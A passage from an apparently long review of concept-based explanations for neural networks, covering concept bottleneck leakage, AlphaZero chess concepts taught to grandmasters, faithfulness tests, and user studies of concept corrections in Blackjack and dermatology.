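| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 2,648 | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

All the bottlenecks in the table use an average of five concepts. The new method was less accurate than the original network by 3 to 4 percentage points on birds and everyday objects, and by almost 7 points on skin lesions. It beat the other bottlenecks by 4.6 to 10 points. The best competitor on ImageNet was the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, which had done much better in their own tests, where it could use more concepts. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the skin lesions.

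The method does not eliminate concept leakage. When the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words, the model was still far more accurate than chance. The real concepts did better than random words when explanations used an average of three to five concepts, but had little or no advantage at ten or more. The low limit therefore preserves the real concepts' advantage as well as keeping explanations short.

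Some of the names for skin lesion concepts were doubtful. The model associated harmless moles with terms for skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 had misread the highlighting around the moles. In another case, the explanation showed that the model had diagnosed basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist might have noticed this error, but GPT-4.1 supplied both the names and the labels used to check them. The paper's high scores for concept prediction therefore show that the new layer learned to reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, but they don't show whether a dermatologist would agree with those labels.

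### Concepts without a word

All of these naming methods assume that a suitable description exists in a language people already use. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this is often false. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a model can have concepts we have no word for. They also expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close examination.

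Giving such a concept a familiar name can mislead people. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single activation in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues say that people who see this name may assume the neuron represents their own idea of sentiment. They prefer a new name, such as "sentiment_M", as a reminder that its exact meaning is still unknown. More generally, they want researchers to create new words for machine concepts, at a level of detail that makes the words useful in many situations.

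They discuss several opposing views. One is that improved models will come to share our concepts. They reply that a model with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that we lack. Another is that we can describe any new concept by combining existing words. They accept that this may be possible, but say that long descriptions are too clumsy to reason with, just as it would be clumsy to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one. This reply seems weaker for medical explanations than for research, because a doctor checking one diagnosis can read a long description, and dermatologists built the term "blue-whitish veil" out of ordinary words.

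The answer depends on what models represent, so neither side can settle the matter by argument. Chess is a good test case because players have a rich vocabulary and the best programs play better than any human.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had learned human concepts. For each concept, they trained linear models on up to 100,000 positions to predict the concept from the activations at each layer. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Others, such as king safety, came from the formula that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to score positions.

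The researchers could predict many of these concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the difference in the number of each type of piece, and the resulting weights were close to the values players traditionally assign to the pieces. So a network can learn many of a field's concepts without any human examples, which counts against the strongest version of the objection.

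However, accuracy usually stopped improving after about the tenth of the network's 20 main layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. When McGrath and colleagues broke down the later layers' activations without using labels, they could not explain most of the parts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". The deeper layers might also be dropping information they no longer need for choosing a move.

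### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves before choosing one, and the researchers compared the activations along its preferred sequence with those along worse ones, rather than using a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, they searched for a direction with few non-zero entries that scored the preferred sequence higher at every step. Such a direction should represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. For plans that prevent something, they searched for a direction that scored the preferred sequence lower.

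They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- A concept had to be teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- A concept had to be new. They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns for human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

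Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. In one of the layers searched, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for human games spanned 7,857, only about 5% fewer.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

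| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four experts improved. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but if we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, the mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

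The researchers call the study a proof of concept and list other possible reasons for the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. The largest gain also came from the player who had solved none of the puzzles at first and so could only improve. A comparison group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts would have helped separate these explanations.

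One puzzle gives an example of a new concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players already know each of these ideas, but not this combination. Each round had four puzzles for this concept. The grandmaster solved none before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two afterwards.

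Schut and colleagues described the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends. That description fits many chess plans, and they acknowledge that their descriptions may not capture the concept fully. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' view that existing words can describe poorly what a model has learned. It also suggests that experts may be able to learn such a concept from examples before anyone has a word for it.

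Teaching doctors this way would be harder. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves because the program is known to play better than they do. A dermatologist studying examples of an unnamed feature would often need biopsy results to tell whether it was a sign of disease or an artifact such as a pen mark.

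## Controlled tests of faithfulness to the model

To detect when a concept explanation misdescribes a model, researchers need a case where they already know the right explanation. They can create one by giving a model concepts useless for its task, withholding a concept it needs, or changing a concept and checking whether the output changes. These tests have exposed errors that don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

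### A code inside a correct score

Suppose a bottleneck model scores moles for a blue-whitish veil, and a score above 0.5 means that a veil is present. If harmless moles with a veil always score 0.8 and melanomas with a veil always score 0.9, the model detects the veil correctly in both. But the part of the model that makes the diagnosis can use the difference in scores to separate the melanomas from the harmless moles. The doctor sees "veil present" in both cases and can't tell why the diagnoses differ. This is concept leakage, as with the pen mark that raised a veil score, but here the leaked information is the diagnosis.

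In an early demonstration, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for the part of a bottleneck model that predicts concepts. They found that a model can score a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. They attributed this to joint training, which rewards the model for including any information that helps predict the answer in the concept scores, and suggested training the concept predictor independently of the task.

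*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this isn't enough. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They also trained the concept predictor first, before it could learn anything about the task. The model was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had used only the meaning of the concepts.

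Every correct answer was "no", but the scores still varied from picture to picture. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures differed most. A classifier given only that position could tell odd from even 86% of the time. The model had therefore turned two irrelevant concepts into a rough description of the picture.

Another test left out a concept that the model needed. Each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. Only two of the numbers had concept labels. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model that uses only the two labelled concepts can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also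 predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true concepts contain no information about it.

Giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes contained information about the other two. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if *a* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *a* and *a*² are uncorrelated, but *a* determines *a*².

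### Measuring leakage

In these tests, the researchers knew how well an honest model could do. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a measure. It subtracts the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts from the model's own accuracy, and counts any negative result as zero:

Λ = max(accuracy of model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

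For the odd and even digits, Λ is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The measure can miss leakage in a model that makes enough other mistakes to stay below the limit. On real data, the limit is usually unknown.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* suggests a test that needs only labelled data. The researcher ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer and starts with the least relevant ones. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the scores contain information that the concepts don't.

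Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose a quarter of all moles fall into each of these groups, and the model gives every mole in a group the same veil score:

| | Melanoma | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Veil | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No veil | 0.2 | 0.1 |

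With a cut-off at 0.5, the model detects veils perfectly. In this invented dataset, the presence of a veil is independent of the diagnosis, so the mutual information between the true concept and the diagnosis is 0 bits. The exact score determines the diagnosis, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Parisini and colleagues call this excess concepts-task leakage. They measure interconcept leakage in a similar way, by checking whether the score for one concept gives more information about another concept than the first concept's true value would.

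In one of their experiments, the task was to predict whether at least one of two concepts was present. When training gave little weight to concept accuracy, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answers than like the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues report that, across models and datasets, their two measures predicted how models responded to concept corrections better than earlier measures did. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach. Mutual information is easy to calculate for the table above but hard to estimate when each concept is a long list of numbers, as in concept embedding models.

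### Remedies and their price

Rounding the scores removes the leakage but also discards the model's uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* keeps some of that uncertainty by running the concept predictor several times with different units randomly switched off, rounding the scores in each run, and combining the results. An uncertain score such as 0.55 then becomes "yes" in some runs and "no" in others. This method removed the leakage as plain rounding did, and was more accurate on two datasets designed to contain ambiguous cases.

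Parisini and colleagues say that leakage is impossible by definition if a model uses rounded scores and its two parts are trained independently. The part that computes the answer is then trained only on true concept values, so it can't learn a code. But this doesn't make the concepts meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts revealed more about the images than one might expect. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million groups of images, whatever the questions are.

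Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), tried to remove two causes of leakage: the list of concepts may be too short for the task, and the concept predictor may be too simple to capture how concepts depend on each other. Their model predicts concepts one after another, taking earlier ones into account, and has a side channel for information missing from the list. It was about as accurate as models with leakage, and it predicted concepts and responded to corrections much better. One drawback is that the information in the side channel isn't tied to named concepts. A side channel can also come to dominate the answer, as it did in the lung nodule model of Ali and colleagues.

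Blocking leakage without a side channel can greatly reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* compares two models that identify bird species with only 22 labelled concepts. An independently trained bottleneck was 47.6% accurate, while a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled units was 73.3% accurate and predicted the concepts almost as well. The paper argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs information that they leave out. It calls leakage benign if this extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a user corrects.

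Hybrids of this kind usually ignore corrections. To prevent this, the paper adds a term to the training objective, which inserts the true values *c* of all concepts and penalises any remaining error in the answer:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

When this term was weighted heavily, the hybrid responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the independent bottleneck's five largest. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.0 with an independent bottleneck.

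This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as one without leakage. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of smaller ones add up to a large contribution, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than the 22 named concepts. The paper argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict bottleneck couldn't explain more. That is reasonable if users know the explanation is partial.

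Sometimes the missing part is what the user needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the score for tumour grade also encodes a prediction about spread, a clinician can't check that prediction, and correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. The best remedy here is probably to add the missing concept, if someone can name and label it.

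### When the examples change the explanation

Post-hoc methods have no bottleneck through which information can leak, but their explanations depend on the images that researchers use to define each concept. Ramaswamy, Kim, Fong and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, explained the same model using different labelled datasets and got very different explanations, so at least some of the differences came from the datasets.

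They also found that the concepts in an explanation were often harder to learn than the class they were supposed to explain. This is suspicious, because a network that easily recognises a class is unlikely to do so using concepts it can hardly detect. In a study with people, they put the practical upper limit at 32 concepts per explanation, while existing methods often used hundreds or thousands. Limiting the number makes an explanation easier to read but can leave out reasons that mattered.

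In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut, Noble and Gal (2024) found that concept activation vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. In a melanoma task, the choice of images used as negative examples of the concept substantially affected a vector's meaning.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation responds to veils and another to dark pigment, and the network computes its melanoma score from pigment alone, as z = 3a₂ − 2. Moles with veils have average activations of (1, 1). The researcher takes the difference between this average and that of the comparison images as the concept vector:

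| Comparison images | Their average | "Veil" vector, scaled to length 1 | Sensitivity of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.1 |
| Equally dark moles without veils | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

With everyday photographs, the test finds that veils strongly raise the melanoma score. With matched moles, it correctly finds that they have no effect.

Better comparison images don't reduce the model's accuracy, because the model itself doesn't change. But researchers have to know which other properties to match, and for rare signs there may be too few suitable images. They can also check for entanglement by comparing the vectors of different concepts. If "veil" and "dark pigment" point in nearly the same direction, researchers can't tell a high score for one from a high score for the other.

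### Necessary and sufficient concepts

When researchers remove a concept to test whether a model uses it, the result depends on which other concepts are present, so they distinguish sufficient sets of concepts from necessary ones. A set is sufficient if the model keeps its answer when only those concepts remain, and necessary if the model changes its answer when only those concepts are removed.

Consider two models that diagnose melanoma when z is above 0, where V and S are 1 if a mole has a veil or streaks and 0 if not. For a mole with both:

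| | z with both | z with one removed | z with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2V + 2S − 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| z = 2V + 2S − 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

In the first model, either sign is sufficient and neither is necessary. An experimenter who removed one concept at a time would see no change in the diagnosis and might conclude that the model used neither. In the second model, each sign is necessary, and only the two together are sufficient.

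Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. They call a smallest sufficient set an abductive explanation, and a smallest set whose removal changes the answer a contrastive one. A list of 200 concepts has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to try. One of their search methods tries only single concepts and pairs, which still leaves 20,100 sets. They also assume that restoring a concept never turns the model away from its original answer. This assumption lets them check each set with one run of the model's final part, instead of trying every combination of the remaining concepts. They report experiments that support the assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against the answer.

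The searches found hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few covered most images. The researchers looked most closely at four kinds of correct or incorrect classification. For each kind, five or fewer explanations together covered every image in the test under at least one way of erasing concepts. The most frequent explanations also tended to recur when the researchers split the images into two groups.

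The number of explanations they found depended heavily on how they erased concepts. For correctly recognised cars, one search method found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with their own erasure procedure, 167 with a second and 56 with a third. For one type of network, the third procedure often changed the prediction before it had erased anything, so they stopped using it there. An erasure can therefore change a prediction by damaging the representation rather than by removing a concept the model needed.

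Some of the explanations make little sense. "Fairy" or "coal" was sufficient for CLIP to recognise satellite images of annual crops, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". CLIP may rely on these unlikely concepts, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else. Removing a direction shows that it matters to the prediction, but checking that its label is correct requires a separate test.

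### Training a model to use its concepts

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) built causal tests into training. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, adds a concept layer and a new output to a trained network without changing that network's weights. Each concept has a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction can indicate how it appears. A vector of zeros contributes nothing to the output.

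Let h(M) be the output for all the concept vectors together, h(0) the output when they are all zero, and Δ_j the change from h(0) when only concept *j* is switched on. Training adds three main conditions to the usual ones:

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: h(0) plus the sum of Δ_j over the concepts that are present should equal the correct output.
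- Independence: h(M) − h(0) should equal the sum of Δ_j over all concepts.

"Necessity" here means that absent concepts have no effect, whereas Canizales and colleagues use the term for whether removing present concepts changes the answer.

In one experiment, a simulated aircraft follows another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. To measure the effect of each concept, Rountree and colleagues compare similar flights that differ in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving. They build mixtures, taking some concept vectors from one flight and some from the other, and record how far the output moves when each vector is exchanged. They then look at the vectors for concepts that did not change between the flights. For an aircraft that is climbing in lead pursuit, these are the shares of the total effect:

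| | Lead (present) | Lag (absent) | Climb (present) | Dive (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 62.8% | 4.6% | 32.0% | 0.6% |
| Earlier wrapper, CW-Net | 30.5% | 41.0% | 10.6% | 17.8% |

The earlier wrapper had identified the two pairs of concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy, but its output responded more to the absent concepts than to the present ones.

| Task | Effect of present concepts in CCW-Net | In the comparison model | Error of CCW-Net | Error of the comparison model |
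|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 50.0% (CW-Net) | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Driving game | 89.8% | 33.1% (CW-Net) | 0.0419 | 0.0015 |
| 200 bird species | 91.3% | 41.6% (concept bottleneck) | | |

The errors are mean squared differences from the correct control commands. CCW-Net lost little accuracy on the aircraft task, but in the driving game its error was about 28 times as large as the other model's, although both could complete the track. Most of the improvement, and apparently the loss of accuracy, came from the new design rather than the causal conditions. Without these conditions, the share was still 88.1% for the aircraft and 87.5% for driving, and the errors were nearly the same. The bird model didn't use the causal conditions.

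A high share does not always mean a better explanation. The absence of a concept can be a good reason for a prediction. A birdwatcher may rule out a species because a bird has no crest, and a bottleneck model that does the same would score worse on this measure. The necessity condition also trains the model to ignore an absent concept when someone switches it on, so a doctor who adds a sign that the model missed might find that nothing changes. And when flights differ only in whether the aircraft climbs or dives, a change in the output caused by the "lead pursuit" vector counts as a success. A pilot in lead pursuit may well steer differently in a climb, but a vector of 16 numbers can also hold leaked information about the climb itself.

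Disentanglement scores and concept accuracy are common substitutes for causal tests, but two other results are reasons not to rely on them. A model trained to separate concepts got a perfect disentanglement score of 1.000 on the aircraft task, but present concepts accounted for only 47.6% of the effect. In a separate set of runs, giving CCW-Net wrong concept labels in 10% of cases reduced the share for present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%. This sensitivity to wrong labels matters in medicine, where experts often disagree about labels.

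### An audit of concept detectors

Most of these tests examine the step from concepts to an answer. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) instead audited the step from an image to its concepts. They used 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They tested two systems, neither of which made a diagnosis. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, while Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that processes images and text, answered a fixed set of questions about each photograph.

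The audit divides a photograph into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations of them, and records how each concept score changes. It does this 50 times per photograph. A second model then learns to predict the changes from the list of blacked-out regions, giving more weight to versions that remain similar to the original. Mollapour and colleagues report five measures:

- Attribution accuracy measures whether the regions that influence a concept score are the medically relevant ones.
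- Fidelity measures how well the second model predicts the changes in the score.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence they hide and how much the score changes.
- Stability measures how much the explanation stays the same after they add a date or a hospital logo.
- Consistency measures how much the results vary when they repeat the audit on the same photograph.

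On fidelity, the second model explained 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for Qwen. For Qwen, a user would therefore be relying on an imitation that leaves about half of the variation unexplained, which is the problem Rudin raised about such imitations.

The faithfulness results varied by concept. With one of the two ways of weighting the altered photographs, MedSAM showed a statistically significant relationship in only three of the 12 combinations of concept and dataset. Qwen showed a significant relationship in four combinations, all for blood vessels, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71. MedSAM's attributions for lesions ranked the relevant regions worse than chance in all four datasets. Qwen's attribution figures are hard to use because at least 12 of them match fidelity scores elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, probably through a copying error.

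Stability is the number of elements that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one explanation has regions 1, 2 and 3 and the other has regions 2, 3 and 4, stability is 0.5. After the researchers added a date, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored 0.96 to 0.98. After they added a logo, its explanations for blood vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43. Adding a date barely changed Qwen's explanations for lesions, but those for the optic disc scored 0.43 to about 0.66 in every dataset. Consistency also varied by concept and dataset. A hospital would therefore have to test each concept in either system separately rather than approve them as a group.

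The trial was small, and seven regions are too coarse for signs as small as microaneurysms. Blacking out a region also creates an image unlike any real retina, so the black patch itself may change the score. Mollapour and colleagues say the audit does not prove causation, and no clinicians checked whether its results would help them.

### Robots and Sudoku

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found problems such as noisy, missing or subjective concept labels in all ten of the most widely used datasets. The bird dataset, which 72 of the papers used, had all of these problems.

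They propose artificial data instead. One of their tasks is to sort pictures of 7,680 robots into two fictional types by a known rule about nine body parts, so the experimenter always knows the correct explanation. The experimenter can hide a relevant part from the list of concepts, add errors to the labels, or lower the resolution so far that a person can't detect a robot's mouth but a machine still can.

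Another task is to check whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. If the model makes independent errors on 1% of the concepts, it will wrongly reject a valid board with probability 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. So a model can fail often even when its concepts are almost always right and its rule is perfect. On real data, someone might easily blame the rule for these failures.

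If a method gives the wrong explanation even for robots, there is little reason to trust it for moles. But success with robots is weaker evidence that it will work for moles, because a robot's parts have exact definitions and can vary separately, unlike most signs of disease. Flipping labels at random is also an imperfect imitation of doctors' mistakes, because doctors are more likely to disagree about the same difficult cases. A model can learn that pattern of disagreement, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

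## Behavioural experiments with people using concept explanations

Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in their knee model with a program that inserted the true values. Real users have to spot the errors themselves, and they may change scores that were right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) provided sliders to change the concept scores and recorded how people used them. They ran two studies, one with lay people playing Blackjack and the other with people who had expertise in dermatology.

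### Blackjack with a concept model

In Blackjack, players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, the first without a model. At each move they could take another card, stop, or give up the hand for a smaller loss. A concept bottleneck model took a picture of the cards as input, predicted concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

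Furby and colleagues used two versions of the model. The accurate one chose the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. They trained the other on pictures in which aces and sevens had a different design, so it often misread those cards in the games. It still got 96.4% of the concepts right, but only 81.3% of the moves. Four groups of about 13 people used each model. The first group saw only the suggested move, the second also saw concepts, the third could also change the concepts with sliders, and the fourth had sliders and a heatmap for each concept. The table shows how often participants chose the correct move.

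| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders, but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, and used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Sliders and heatmaps, but did not use the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |

These figures are all for subgroups, because some summary rows in the paper's table look wrong. The rows for each model as a whole repeat the figures for the groups without explanations. The rows for people who did and did not use the sliders contradict both the subgroup figures and the text, so their labels are probably swapped.

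Showing the concepts raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points with the accurate model and 3.3 with the inaccurate one (p = 0.042). The test was one-tailed, meaning it counted only differences in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People with sliders also saw the concepts, but with the accurate model they did about as well as people who saw only the suggested move. That may be because they saw all the concepts, while the groups without sliders saw just three, and people tend to prefer short explanations. Still, I would call this modest evidence that concepts help.

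Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them. These 23 were more accurate than the others when the model was inaccurate, but they had chosen to use the sliders and may have been more careful players already. Across both models, they were not statistically significantly more accurate than people who had sliders but did not use them (p = 0.195) or people who had no sliders (p = 0.27).

### Better concepts without better answers

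In most conditions, people's changes made the concept scores more accurate, but predictions improved only for the inaccurate Blackjack model. The predictions of the accurate Blackjack model and of the skin model in the second study stayed about the same or got worse.

Most changes were too small to alter the model's output. Only 29 of the 243 changes in Blackjack altered the suggested move, and 14 of 93 altered the skin model's diagnosis. For example, in a model that adds up weighted concepts, correcting "brown" from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.3 raises a total of −1 to −0.7, which is still negative, so the prediction stays the same.

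A true correction can even make the answer worse. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma when z is above 0, with

z = 3A − 3B + 1

and the mole is a melanoma that has both signs, A and B. If the model misses both, z is 1 and the diagnosis is right, because the two errors cancel out. A doctor who notices B but not A changes z to −2, and the diagnosis becomes wrong, although the model now has one more concept right. Koh and colleagues' program started with the concept that had helped most in earlier tests, but a person with a slider doesn't know which one that is.

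People also used the sliders to explore how the model behaved. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if someone moved a concept only once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and as exploratory otherwise. By that rule, 160 of the 243 changes in Blackjack and 45 of the 93 in the skin study were exploratory. Exploring is sensible, but it means the final scores don't always reflect what the person believed.

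Furby and colleagues' own explanation is that people and models weight concepts differently. They cite a study by Barker and colleagues in which people disagreed widely about which concepts were present. In that study, a concept model also performed worse with the people's concepts than with its own.

Corrections may also help when wrongly detected concepts lead people to reject a correct answer, according to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). The evidence is one exploratory analysis (p = 0.042), which found a small effect and covered cases with at most two concept errors.

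### Ten skin images and the trouble with agreement

The 12 participants in the second study were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each judged the same ten images, each showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on seven of the ten images. Everyone had concepts and sliders, and half also had heatmaps.

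Participants were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. But nobody judged the images without the model's output or with only its diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the concepts helped. Accuracy was 81.7% with heatmaps and 75.0% without (p = 0.09). The seven people who used the sliders scored 78.6%, and the five who didn't scored 78.0%.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often participants agreed with the model's diagnosis. Participants agreed 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone. In the 32 or so cases where they used the sliders, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Since 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, the researchers conclude that corrections helped people calibrate their trust.

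This doesn't follow, because people probably use the sliders when they already doubt the diagnosis, and that doubt may have caused the corrections. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy can also occur with very poor judgement. If the model diagnoses seven of ten images correctly, a doctor who follows four of the right diagnoses and all three wrong ones agrees with it 70% of the time but gets only four images right.

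Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the published figures allow a better estimate. Let m be the model's accuracy, A the rate of agreement with its first diagnosis and C the participants' accuracy. The share of right diagnoses that they followed, R, and the share of wrong ones, W, are then

R = (A + C − (1 − m)) / 2m

W = 1/2 + (A − C) / 2(1 − m)

With m = 0.70, A = 0.775 and C = 0.783, R is about 90% and W about 49%, so participants ended up with the model's answer in roughly half the cases where it was wrong. Some of these matches may not reflect overreliance, because a doctor and a model can independently get a difficult image wrong. To separate overreliance from independent errors, researchers would need to record each doctor's diagnosis before showing the model's.

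Agreement was even harder to interpret in Blackjack. The paper concludes that corrections increased trust, because people agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves where they used the sliders and 77.1% of other moves. But it counted a match with any of the model's suggestions as agreement, including suggestions that appeared after someone moved a slider. A player who adjusted the concepts until the model suggested the move they already wanted would count as trusting it. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was 76.7%, almost the same as without the sliders.

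### Stated trust and understanding

When people rate a model's explanations, their answers may mostly reflect whether the model seemed to work. Furby and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with ten statements about the explanations, then divided the sum of the answers by the highest possible sum. With the accurate Blackjack model, the score was 0.78 for people who had seen concepts and 0.74 for people who had seen no explanation.

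Stated trust can also be misleading. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that people may also follow wrong advice without trusting the model, either by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. Measures of agreement and stated trust therefore cannot replace separate scores for right and wrong advice.

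### Noticing a bad reason

A concept explanation is also supposed to let people catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how 33 lay people judged concepts of varying quality. They saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Five snippets from other photographs showed what the AI had supposedly seen. There was no real AI, and Müller chose all the snippets by hand. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five kinds of concept were:

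| Kind of concept | What the snippets showed | Average rating, all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalising | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
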